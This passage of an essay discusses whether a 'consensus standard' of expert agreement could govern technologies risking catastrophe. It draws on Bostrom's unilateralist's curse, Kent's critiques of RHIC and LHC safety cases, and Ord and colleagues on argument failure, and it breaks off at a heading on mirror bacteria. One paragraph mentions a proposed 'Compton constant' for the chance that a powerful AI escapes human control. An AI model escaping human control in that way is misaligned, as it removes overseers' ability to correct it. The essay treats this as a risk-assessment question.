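An online essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that the curse affects only people who act naively on their first impression. In its model, several people each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. With 15 people whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, sensible people who like the paper would publish it only about 15 percent of the time, because they allow for what the others' silence might mean. This helps a good deal, but a group decision helps much more. With the same numbers, the chances of error under different rules are as follows.

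| Rule | A harmful paper comes out | A good paper does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish, and all trust their first impression | 99% | Almost 0 |
| Anyone may publish, but all allow for the curse | 43% | 18% |
| A majority must approve | 2% | 2% |
| At least 12 of the 15 must approve | Almost 0 | 54% |
| All 15 must approve | Almost 0 | 99% |

The last row shows the curse in reverse, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the same problem. When any member of a group can block a step, the most pessimistic judgement decides whether it goes ahead, so Armstrong advises people who can block a project to raise their estimate of its benefits. A consensus standard that requires near-unanimity has the same weakness. Even the rule of 12 in 15 suppresses more than half of the good papers, though people may accept that loss when the harmful papers could end civilisation. That share falls quickly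 as experts learn more. If their impressions were right 95 percent of the time, the rule would suppress only about one good paper in 200.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, objects that deference would have prevented a lot of progress. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing against the opinion of his profession. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may well support the mavericks, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his peers would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often too deferential for other reasons. Doctors could have stopped washing their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong, but deference is easier to justify for the few steps that could cause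 an irreversible catastrophe. Deference need not extend to what people think or say.

### When agreement is evidence

Experts can agree for bad reasons. Under Stalin, biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity risked being sent to a labour camp, so agreement among Soviet biologists was not evidence about heredity. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that outsiders should trust a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Shared knowledge is the best explanation only if the experts share standards of evidence and know what they are agreeing to, different kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse. A group can meet each of these conditions to a greater or lesser degree.

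For experts to reach a consensus that a technology is safe, they must mean the same thing by "safe". At a United Nations population conference in Cairo in 1994, delegates from very different countries could all endorse "reproductive rights" partly because they could interpret the phrase differently. Experts could agree that a technology is "safe" in the same way. One engineer might mean that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million, and another that the technology is no worse than what people already use.

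Varied evidence matters because people with different biases sometimes reach the same wrong answer. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. An influential paper seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from continuous treatment with antacids than from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to make the case against the consensus, and he later shared a Nobel Prize. The historian Naomi Oreskes has similarly stressed independent lines of evidence in defending the scientific consensus on climate change, noting that the consensus does not depend on any single method.

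Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reach their conclusions independently. Suppose each of 100 experts has a 30 percent chance of missing a danger. If they err independently, the chance that at least 90 of them miss it is practically zero. If they all rely on a single measurement that has a 30 percent chance of missing the danger, the chance is 30 percent, and the last 99 opinions add nothing to the first. Relying on the same evidence is a particular problem for technologies that nobody has built, because there are few kinds of evidence about them. For an engineered soil bacterium, scientists might have greenhouse trials, an analysis of its genes and the record of similar organisms. Agreement among three teams that each studied a different one of these would be more persuasive than agreement among 300 ecologists who had all read about the same greenhouse trial.

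### How much agreement is enough

Organisations often declare a consensus without measuring it. According to *Measuring social consensus* (2024), consensus in practice rests on the agreement of a committee or the word of gatekeepers. Gatekeepers may then dismiss new evidence because it conflicts with the consensus, which would be dangerous if the evidence showed that an approved technology was unsafe.

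Panels that do count opinions tend to use conventional thresholds. In Delphi studies, experts rate a list of statements over several rounds, and researchers commonly define consensus as 75 percent agreement. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026) used an 80 percent threshold to choose items for a checklist on reporting studies of scientific publications, and a wrong item on such a checklist does little damage.

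Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, sets a much higher standard. He considers a claim settled for good when at least 95 percent of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a fact, and says no claim that met this test has ever been overturned. Critics asked how much diversity is enough. Vickers replies in *Don’t we all believe in scientific facts?* that his test is a sufficient condition, so a claim that fails it may still be true. He excludes the false claims that nineteenth-century physicists were certain of, because nearly all of those physicists were wealthy white men from a few Western countries. That may be a fair judgement, but it makes his perfect record less impressive, since he can exclude an awkward case by judging the scientific community involved not diverse enough.

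The record would be limited evidence about catastrophes even if every case were clear. Vickers's examples include the claims that smoking causes cancer and that humans evolved from apes, for which scientists have decades of observations. The safety of a technology that nobody has built has to be predicted. And if 1,000 comparable claims had passed the test and all had held up, an observer could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such claims fail. A society that wants the chance of extinction to be below one in a million needs better evidence.

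A threshold of 95 percent can also be too strict. In 2023, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues asked scientists at 30 institutions whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19 (*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*). Of the 6,807 who replied, 93.2 percent agreed. Physicists agreed about as often as everyone else, so ignorance of the subject does not explain the shortfall. Some respondents may think science never puts anything beyond reasonable doubt, and others may enjoy being contrary or have clicked the wrong answer. Agreement was 95.2 percent halfway through the survey and fell after a reminder brought in more replies, so a rule that required 95 percent might have passed or failed this claim depending on when the survey closed.

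### The cost of being wrong

Requiring a certain percentage of experts to agree does not determine how sure each of them should be. In his 1953 version of the argument from inductive risk, the philosopher Richard Rudner said this depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier stages of research, such as how pathologists classify borderline tumours in rats exposed to dioxin. If they classify the doubtful cases as harmless, the chemical will look safer before anyone has asked whether the evidence is sufficient.

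To express Rudner's idea mathematically, let *d* be the chance that a technology is dangerous, *L* the loss from wrongly calling it safe and *C* the loss from wrongly withholding approval. Calling it safe has the lower expected loss when *dL* is less than (1 − *d*)*C*, that is, when *d* is below *C*/(*C* + *L*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If wrongly calling the technology safe is a million times worse, the threshold is about one in a million.

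This is a problem for the consensus standard, because *C* includes the benefits that people lose while they wait. Experts who set their own threshold would therefore be weighing benefits against danger, which the standard is meant to prevent. One solution is for legislators to set the threshold in advance and for experts to report only probabilities. This resembles the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's reply to Rudner. Rudner had anticipated that reply, and pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the claim that the probability is correct.

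*On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* (Carter and Peterson, 2014) argues that because of such doubts, a rule needs to specify both how small the risk must be and how sure experts must be that it is that small. But Carter and Peterson also show that setting these limits separately produces odd results. A rule that demands 95 percent confidence could approve a technology whose estimated risk is just under the limit and reject one whose estimated risk is a thousand times smaller, because experts were 94 percent confident in the second estimate.

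Part of the oddity disappears if experts are asked under the rule only how confident they are that the risk is below the limit. An expert whose best estimate is far below the limit will usually be more confident. But that confidence doesn't show how high the risk would be if the expert were wrong. Someone who is 95 percent sure that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, but thinks it is 10 percent if they are wrong, should put the overall chance at about 0.5 percent.

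Carter and Peterson also ask whose interests should determine how serious a harm is, if more serious harms require less evidence. An environmental agency may consider the loss of a salmon species in Alaska grave, while a construction company may not. Averaging their views would not help much, because each side's interests stay the same regardless of the actual damage. This is less of a problem for the consensus standard, since hardly anyone considers human extinction a minor harm.

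### Combining the experts' numbers

Disagreement within a group can have the same effect as doubt in one person's mind. Suppose 95 of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and the other 5 put it at 10 percent. Whether the technology passes a limit of one in 10,000 depends on how the organisers combine the answers.

| Measure | Result | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experts below the limit | 95% | Yes, if the rule requires 95% agreement |
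| Median | 1 in a million | Yes |
| Geometric mean | About 1.8 in a million | Yes |
| Average | About 0.5%, or 1 in 200 | No |
| Highest estimate | 10% | No |

The median is the middle answer, so it would be the same even if the five pessimists had said 100 percent. That is useful when extreme answers come from cranks or careless respondents, and Bostrom and colleagues favour majority voting partly for this reason. But the median would also stay the same if the five were specialists who had found a real flaw. The geometric mean, which is the hundredth root of the 100 answers multiplied together, gives the pessimists slightly more influence.

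Averaging makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right and nobody can tell which one is. For the technology to pass under this approach, a decision-maker would have to think the five pessimists had less than about one chance in 1,000 of being right, which would be a bold judgement about qualified experts. But the average is easy to manipulate. With a panel of 100 and a limit of one in 10,000, one member can block the technology by answering 1 percent, whatever the other 99 say.

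No formula for combining the experts' answers can recover information they have not provided. If all 95 optimists rely on one model and the five pessimists have found an error in it, the pessimists are probably right, but if the pessimists misread a table, their answers should count for nothing. According to a comment on the essay that defends unilateral action, when forecasters who seldom think alike agree, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock becomes more confident than any of them. This would be reckless if the forecasters had all trained in one laboratory. Before combining any numbers, organisers should find out where they came from and let the experts revise them after hearing each other's reasons.

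### Who counts as an expert

The result also depends on whom the organisers ask. A narrow group knows the subject best, but its members may share teachers and assumptions. Vickers and colleagues mention that geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia were once biased against continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A broader group is harder to accuse of bias, but many of its members will be repeating what they have heard. Vickers and colleagues think the best choice depends on the question. A catastrophe usually involves several fields. For example, microbiologists might understand how an engineered bacterium grows without knowing how farmers would cope if it spread.

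People also choose their own fields. Someone who considers a technology too dangerous to build is unlikely to spend a career building it, so its leading specialists will tend to be optimists. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about votes among people able to take some action, which may exclude those who could have acquired the ability but thought the action a bad idea. People who study a technology's dangers will tend to be pessimists, since few of them would have started if they had thought it harmless. Builders are experts on how the technology works, but their jobs may depend on the verdict, and the physicist Adrian Kent called for disinterested reviewers of particle colliders for that reason. A sensible panel would hear evidence from builders and professional critics but give most of the votes to people from neighbouring fields who have no stake in the answer.

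Money can distort expert opinion toward doubt or toward agreement. When regulators have to prove danger, companies profit from doubt, and tobacco firms spent decades encouraging it. If companies instead need a consensus that their products are safe, they profit from agreement. Miller imagines that several kinds of study support a consensus that second-hand smoke does not cause lung cancer, and that people then learn tobacco companies paid for all of them. The evidence would still look varied, but the companies' money would explain the agreement at least as well as the claim being true. He therefore requires social diversity, including different sources of funding, as well as varied evidence.

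Manufactured doubt would also remain a danger. A rival firm could pay a few scientists to object to a safe product, and this would cost little if the standard required near-unanimity.

Experts can also produce false reassurance without being paid for it. In 1956, the US National Academy of Sciences published a consensus report on the biological effects of radiation. Miller, drawing on the philosopher John Beatty, describes how the geneticists who wrote it concealed serious disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they believed the public could not cope with uncertainty. Anonymous polls make such disagreements harder to conceal, because experts can dissent without embarrassing their colleagues. These polls are becoming easier to organise. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to join a polling network at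 Durham University for 2024–27, according to C-SCOPE's *The Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation*.

### Should a small minority have a veto?

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker holds that a consensus exists only when nobody dissents. Miller rejects this because wide agreement in science is rarely complete. A few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, but it would be strange to say there is no consensus that it does. If 100 experts each independently have a 95 percent chance of accepting a true claim, all of them will accept it only 0.6 percent of the time, but more than 90 will accept it about 97 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity would therefore ban almost every technology, even if every expert were honest and well informed.

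Ignoring minorities is also dangerous, since Marshall was right about ulcers when few scientists agreed with him. We can distinguish him from the scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS by comparing their evidence, but not by counting votes. A consensus standard could therefore apply the same test to a minority's objection as to the original case for a ban, and let the objection block the technology only if it is well argued and other scientists cannot refute it. Five experts who only answered "10 percent" would not meet that test, but one expert with a sound calculation would, whatever the other 99 had answered.

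Somebody still has to decide when an objection has been refuted. The majority could dismiss any argument it dislikes, and letting the dissenters decide would give them a veto. A panel of experts from neighbouring fields could decide instead, preferably after both sides had agreed which experiment or calculation would change their minds. The panel should also have money to fund the dissenters' research. Otherwise a company with a hundred scientists could answer every objection from a lone critic, who might not be able to afford to check the answers.

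## How can experts show that a catastrophe will not happen?

Physicists have more than once had to decide whether an experiment could destroy the world. Each time, most of the specialists who studied the question agreed that it could not, and the experiment went ahead. Their arguments are probably about as good as safety arguments get, since few sciences have theories as well tested as those of physics. Any weakness in these arguments is likely to be worse in safety arguments from other fields.

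### Setting the air on fire

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb started this reaction, the energy might heat the next layer of air, and the fire might spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was worried enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Bethe thought his finding quickly convinced both Teller and Oppenheimer.

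Teller later had Emil Konopinski do a fuller calculation, and in 1946 the two wrote a report on it with Cloyd Marvin. A fire in the air can spread only if the burning region produces energy faster than it loses it. The region loses energy because hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated it. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin was smallest at temperatures that only bombs much larger than those under consideration could produce.

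Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds this analysis convincing but notes that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed for a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They called for more work because the experimental evidence was unsatisfactory. They wrote this a year after the first bomb test, although Bethe insisted that the matter was clear before the test. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it actually contains, which leaves a wide margin for error.

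The best-known estimate of this risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of igniting the planet was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. This figure has little to do with the calculations described above. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three in a million chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, since the 1946 report contains no probabilities. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. According to Nautilus, Bethe had earlier written that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. The Nautilus article also questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton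 took place, since many of his quotations in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

People have still repeated the number, and some, including Horgan, give it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students have proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to the news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Asking companies to publish their reasoning is sensible, but Compton is an awkward model, because Bethe was reassured by an argument from physics and nobody has found a calculation behind Compton's number.

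In 1954, eight years after the ignition report, the American designers of a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of its ingredients, lithium-7, would not react. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen. This was not entirely luck, because the bomb's designers were trying to predict its yield accurately, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were looking for the worst case and chose pessimistic values throughout. Pessimistic values protect against getting a number wrong, but much less against leaving out a reaction altogether, as Castle Bravo's designers did.

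### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, newspapers asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, could destroy the Earth. RHIC would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Physicists were most concerned about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that such strangelets do not exist and that RHIC could not make them if they did. But theorists understood strange matter poorly, so two teams also looked for evidence in nature.

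Two teams used what physicists call the cosmic-ray argument to assess the danger from RHIC, a particle collider at Brookhaven. Fast nuclei from space have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any machine can supply, without destroying it. Wit Busza and colleagues, whom Brookhaven had asked to review the danger, used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper limit on how often RHIC could cause a catastrophe. The other team, which included Arnon Dar and Alvaro de Rujula, used exploding stars. Strangelets made in space would eventually end up inside new stars and blow them up, so the number of explosions astronomers see limits how common strangelets can be.

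Both teams first presented their results as reassuring. Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion, to find how many expected deaths each limit allowed.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 × 10^−11 | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main result | 2 × 10^−8 | 120 |
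| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10^−5 | 60,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. But anyone who relies on an upper limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. De Rujula, who led a panel at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the global population. His objection is hard to defend, because a society that dislikes risk should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the certainty of killing the same expected number of people.

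The teams also misunderstood their own results. Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit was 2 × 10^−8 for each ten-year run, which adds up to 1 over 50 million runs, so it was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although it would allow 600,000 expected deaths.

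After Kent's criticism, Busza's team withdrew the reassuring language, tightened its limits about tenfold and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. It now relied mainly on the theoretical arguments. Kent considers this an adequate scientific response, but he understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the original version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper. A consensus standard would therefore need a rule for what happens when experts withdraw part of the safety case behind an approval.

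### Gaps in the evidence from nature

Even the corrected limits were too low for the usual 95 percent confidence. The Moon calculation sets the limit for RHIC at the level of danger that would have produced, on average, one lethal strangelet on the Moon since it formed. At that level, the Moon would have had a 1/e, or about 37 percent, chance of encountering none, so its survival would not be surprising. Reaching 95 percent confidence requires an average of three, which makes each limit about three times as high.

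In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) looked for ways the evidence could mislead. RHIC collides gold with gold, but the Moon calculation relies on collisions with iron, which is much more common in lunar rock. If only collisions between very heavy nuclei make strangelets, the Moon's survival provides no useful limit on the risk. Strangelets created on the Moon would also be moving fast and might break up before doing any harm, while some of those made in a collider's head-on collisions could be almost at rest. The evidence from stars avoids this problem but assumes that strangelets survive until a star forms. If they last more than a microsecond but less than a million years, those made in a collider could destroy the Earth, even though those made in space would decay before reaching a star.

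None of these possibilities is likely. Kent argues that scientists ordinarily, and rightly, ignore a hypothesis with a 1 percent chance of being true, but cannot ignore it when they want to show that a risk is below one in a million. He also concludes that observations alone can never establish such a limit, because scientists must also assume that the natural events resemble the experiment.

In 2005, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence that planets are safe from such events. People can ask the question only on a planet that has survived, so they would see an intact Earth even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk from colliders below 10^−12 a year. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) notes that this reassuring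 result came after RHIC had already been running for five years.

### Black holes and the courts

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, raised fears about black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the case for its safety changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate rapidly through Hawking radiation, which no experiment had confirmed. When a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned new work.

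A 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did not rely only on the several theories that imply tiny black holes decay quickly. If those theories are wrong, cosmic rays should already have made long-lived black holes, and the Earth could have survived them only if they lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. If they can lose it, the black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or grow fast enough to have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

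Johnson thinks the changing arguments could be evidence that the physicists had started from their conclusion. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety reports, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion". But Ellis also said that physicists could always answer the new speculations with the cosmic-ray argument, and reviewers who find a gap and close it have done their job. CERN's description of the results is harder to excuse. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the safety group turned this into "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then called the group's report "proof". CERN officials had instructions to say that the probability was zero.

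In March 2008, opponents asked an American judge to stop the LHC. No court did, and it started up that September. Johnson argues that judges are badly placed to decide such a case in the usual way, by weighing probabilities and consequences, because the only people who can supply the probabilities tend to have a stake in the experiment. He suggests that judges instead consider how the experts reached their opinion, including whether their careers depended on it and how many debatable steps their argument contained. Judges could also check whether the experts had said the same things when nobody was challenging their experiment. This would help a court detect bias, but biased experts are often right, so it would not show whether the experiment was dangerous.

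### When the argument may be wrong

Mangano said in a talk that if the laws of physics made the LHC dangerous, the chance that a particular star would have survived was below 10^−40. This is not the chance of a disaster, but even so, nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. Ord and colleagues show how to take mistakes into account.

Suppose physicists write a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the report's argument is sound. The report gives *P*(*X*|*A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. But a decision-maker needs *P*(*X*), the probability of the catastrophe all things considered. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add up:

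*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.999 × 10^−9 to the risk, or about one in a billion. The case where it is flawed contributes 10^−3 × 10^−3, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the physicists refined their calculation to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that they have made a mistake.

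Allowing for doubt could also lower a risk estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall only very slightly, while it can rise a great deal. The correction matters only for tiny probabilities. If a report puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent, adding one in a million makes no practical difference.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Some errors are slips in calculation, like the mismatch of units that destroyed a NASA Mars spacecraft in 1999. Others come from a model that omits something, as with Castle Bravo, or from a gap in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was far too low because nobody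 yet knew about radioactivity. Long arguments have more steps that could be wrong. Dar and colleagues needed about 30, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of failing.

The hardest number to estimate is *P*(*X*|not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A flaw in a proof of safety doesn't make the experiment dangerous, and if someone found a mistake in Konopinski's arithmetic, the atmosphere would probably still not ignite. One way to estimate the number is to ask how likely the disaster would have seemed before anyone wrote the report, which depends on whether there is a plausible way for it to happen. This also answers the objection that the formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since there is no known way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world. The formula therefore complements a de minimis threshold but cannot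 replace one.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a number that low, and they wanted further analysis before the LHC started. But they did not show that the chance was higher. A physicist who considers stable black holes far-fetched even without the report would conclude that the LHC easily meets this standard. Years of safe operation cannot settle the disagreement, because a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would almost certainly have left it intact.

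### More than one argument

Experts can make a report more trustworthy by finding another argument that doesn't depend on the first. The table keeps the numbers from the example, with an assumed chance of disaster of one in a billion if at least one argument is sound and one in a thousand if all of them fail.

| Arguments for safety | Chance that all fail | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
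| One | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| Two, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a shared flaw | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| Three, fully independent | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

A second safety argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, but even a small chance that both share a flaw removes most of the gain. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's paper because its arguments are layered, so that each one is needed only if the previous ones fail. The layers are not fully independent, because the same two people built them and all of them rely on current physics. Kent makes a similar point about RHIC, where the evidence from the Moon and stars relied on some of the same theory it was meant to support.

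### Limits, opponents and outsiders

Kent wants society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment. Otherwise, the scientists a laboratory consults will calculate the risk and then decide that it is low enough. He derives a possible limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which limited the chance of certain accidents that might kill about five people to one in a million per year. That is five millionths of an expected death per year. For a catastrophe that would kill six billion people, the equivalent limit is about 10^−15 per year, or one in a million billion. If future generations count too, Kent's rough estimate of the lives at stake rises to 10^17, and the limit falls to about 10^−22 per year.

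These figures show how lenient the RHIC reviewers were, but they would make a poor legal requirement. If the chance of disaster after a failed argument is one in a thousand, reaching 10^−15 would take at least four fully independent arguments, each with no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. No reviewer of RHIC or the LHC produced anything close to this. A legislature that adopted this limit would in effect ban every technology that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, whatever the evidence.

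Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser limit, the "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity. Kent puts that natural risk at roughly one in a billion a year. He objects that a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse the deaths by saying that everyone dies eventually. Kent is right that the comparison does not show what risk is acceptable. But several good arguments together might show that a risk is below one in a billion, and legislators could choose that limit for this reason.

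Any numerical limit also gives proponents a reason to avoid numbers. Johnson reports that after the trouble over RHIC, physicists stopped discussing the LHC in terms of probability. When the astronomer Martin Rees said that the risk was no more than one in 50 million, Ellis obtained a statement from him that he had never made an estimate. A consensus standard with a limit would have to require proponents to publish the probability of a catastrophe, along with the chance that their argument is wrong.

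Kent also recommends dividing the work between two opposed teams, one arguing that the experiment is safe and the other looking for flaws. Ord and colleagues support a similar arrangement, in which the teams repeatedly criticise each other and revise their models. They think such methods could often make errors far less likely. Kent's own work on RHIC suggests they may be right, since a single critic got a team of reviewers to withdraw its main reassurance. The opponents need enough time and data to do more than comment on a finished report.

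Kent also wants disinterested reviewers, but they can be hard to find. All five members of the LHC safety group worked in CERN's theory division, and CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. Outsiders can still check much of the argument. Astronomers can judge whether old white dwarfs are evidence against dangerous black holes, statisticians can check the limits, and risk specialists could have told the RHIC teams that a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth is too high.

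### Learning by building

All these methods assume that experts can judge safety before anyone builds the technology. Martin Peterson doubts that they generally can. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, a new antibody meant to treat inflammation, and all six became critically ill. Peterson (2007), *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, argues that such trials must continue, because knowledge about a drug's safety "cannot be obtained in any other way". A rule against proceeding without that knowledge would prohibit most clinical trials, so no one could ever acquire it. Søren Holm and John Harris similarly object that demanding proof of safety before introducing any new technology would rule out scientific advance, according to *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency*.

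The consensus standard would not ban drug trials, since they cannot end civilisation. But the objection also applies to technologies that could. The LHC might have shown whether Hawking radiation exists and how many dimensions space has, which physicists wanted to know in order to judge whether the LHC was safe. If only the finished machine can provide the evidence, then requiring that evidence before construction permanently prevents the machine from being built.

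The usual reply is that people can test in stages. Peterson himself agrees that the doctors should have waited to see how each volunteer reacted before treating the next. Waiting would not have made the drug safe, but it might have limited the injuries to one person instead of six. He also thinks precaution is useful as a rule about what to believe. If the researchers had assumed that TGN1412 was dangerous until they had good evidence that it was safe, they would probably have given it more slowly.

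Earlier stages can also mislead. The volunteers' organs failed at a fraction of the dose that had seemed safe in macaques, according to *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?*. The review *TGN1412* notes that the monkeys had already released low levels of cytokines, the signalling molecules that later overwhelmed the volunteers, and that the developers had done too few laboratory tests on human cells. Testing in stages helps only if people take weak warnings seriously and keep each step small compared with how wrong their predictions might be. Castle Bravo was two and a half times as powerful as expected, so allowing for an error of 50 percent would not have been enough.

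A trial version of a technology that could cause a catastrophe must be able to fail without causing one, and experts must be able to learn something about the full version from its results. Drugs usually meet both conditions, but colliders may not. Kent suggested a cautious series of experiments to test the new physics before RHIC ran at full power. But Busza's team thought strangelets slightly more likely at the lower energies of an older machine, so starting at low energy might have been the most dangerous part. The LHC did run at reduced energy for its first few years, though this followed an accident that damaged 53 of its magnet units.

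Scientists can sometimes test the parts of a dangerous process without running the whole process. Nobody could safely ignite even a little of the atmosphere if the fire might spread, but physicists could measure how nitrogen nuclei react in a laboratory and use the results in Konopinski's calculation. This works only when a theory explains how the parts combine. Physicists had such a theory for burning air, because energy is conserved whatever else happens. They had a weaker theory for colliders and supplemented it with evidence from the Moon and stars.

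Safety is harder to show for an engineered microbe that can spread in the wild. Biologists can study it in a sealed greenhouse, but the first outdoor trial may be irreversible, and ecology has no law like the conservation of energy that would rule out the worst outcomes. They could first release a version that cannot reproduce, which would be safer but would reveal little about how the real one spreads. AI developers can build and test their systems in stages, but they also lack a theory that predicts what a much more capable system will do. Their evidence of safety therefore depends heavily on whether tests of one system predict the behaviour of the next.

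## Where has a standard like this been applied before?

No country applies the consensus standard to technology in general, but scientists have proposed or followed something like it in a few fields. Mirror life is the closest case. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody should create mirror bacteria "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. Some of the 38 researchers who signed it had once hoped to make such bacteria.

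### Mirror bacteria

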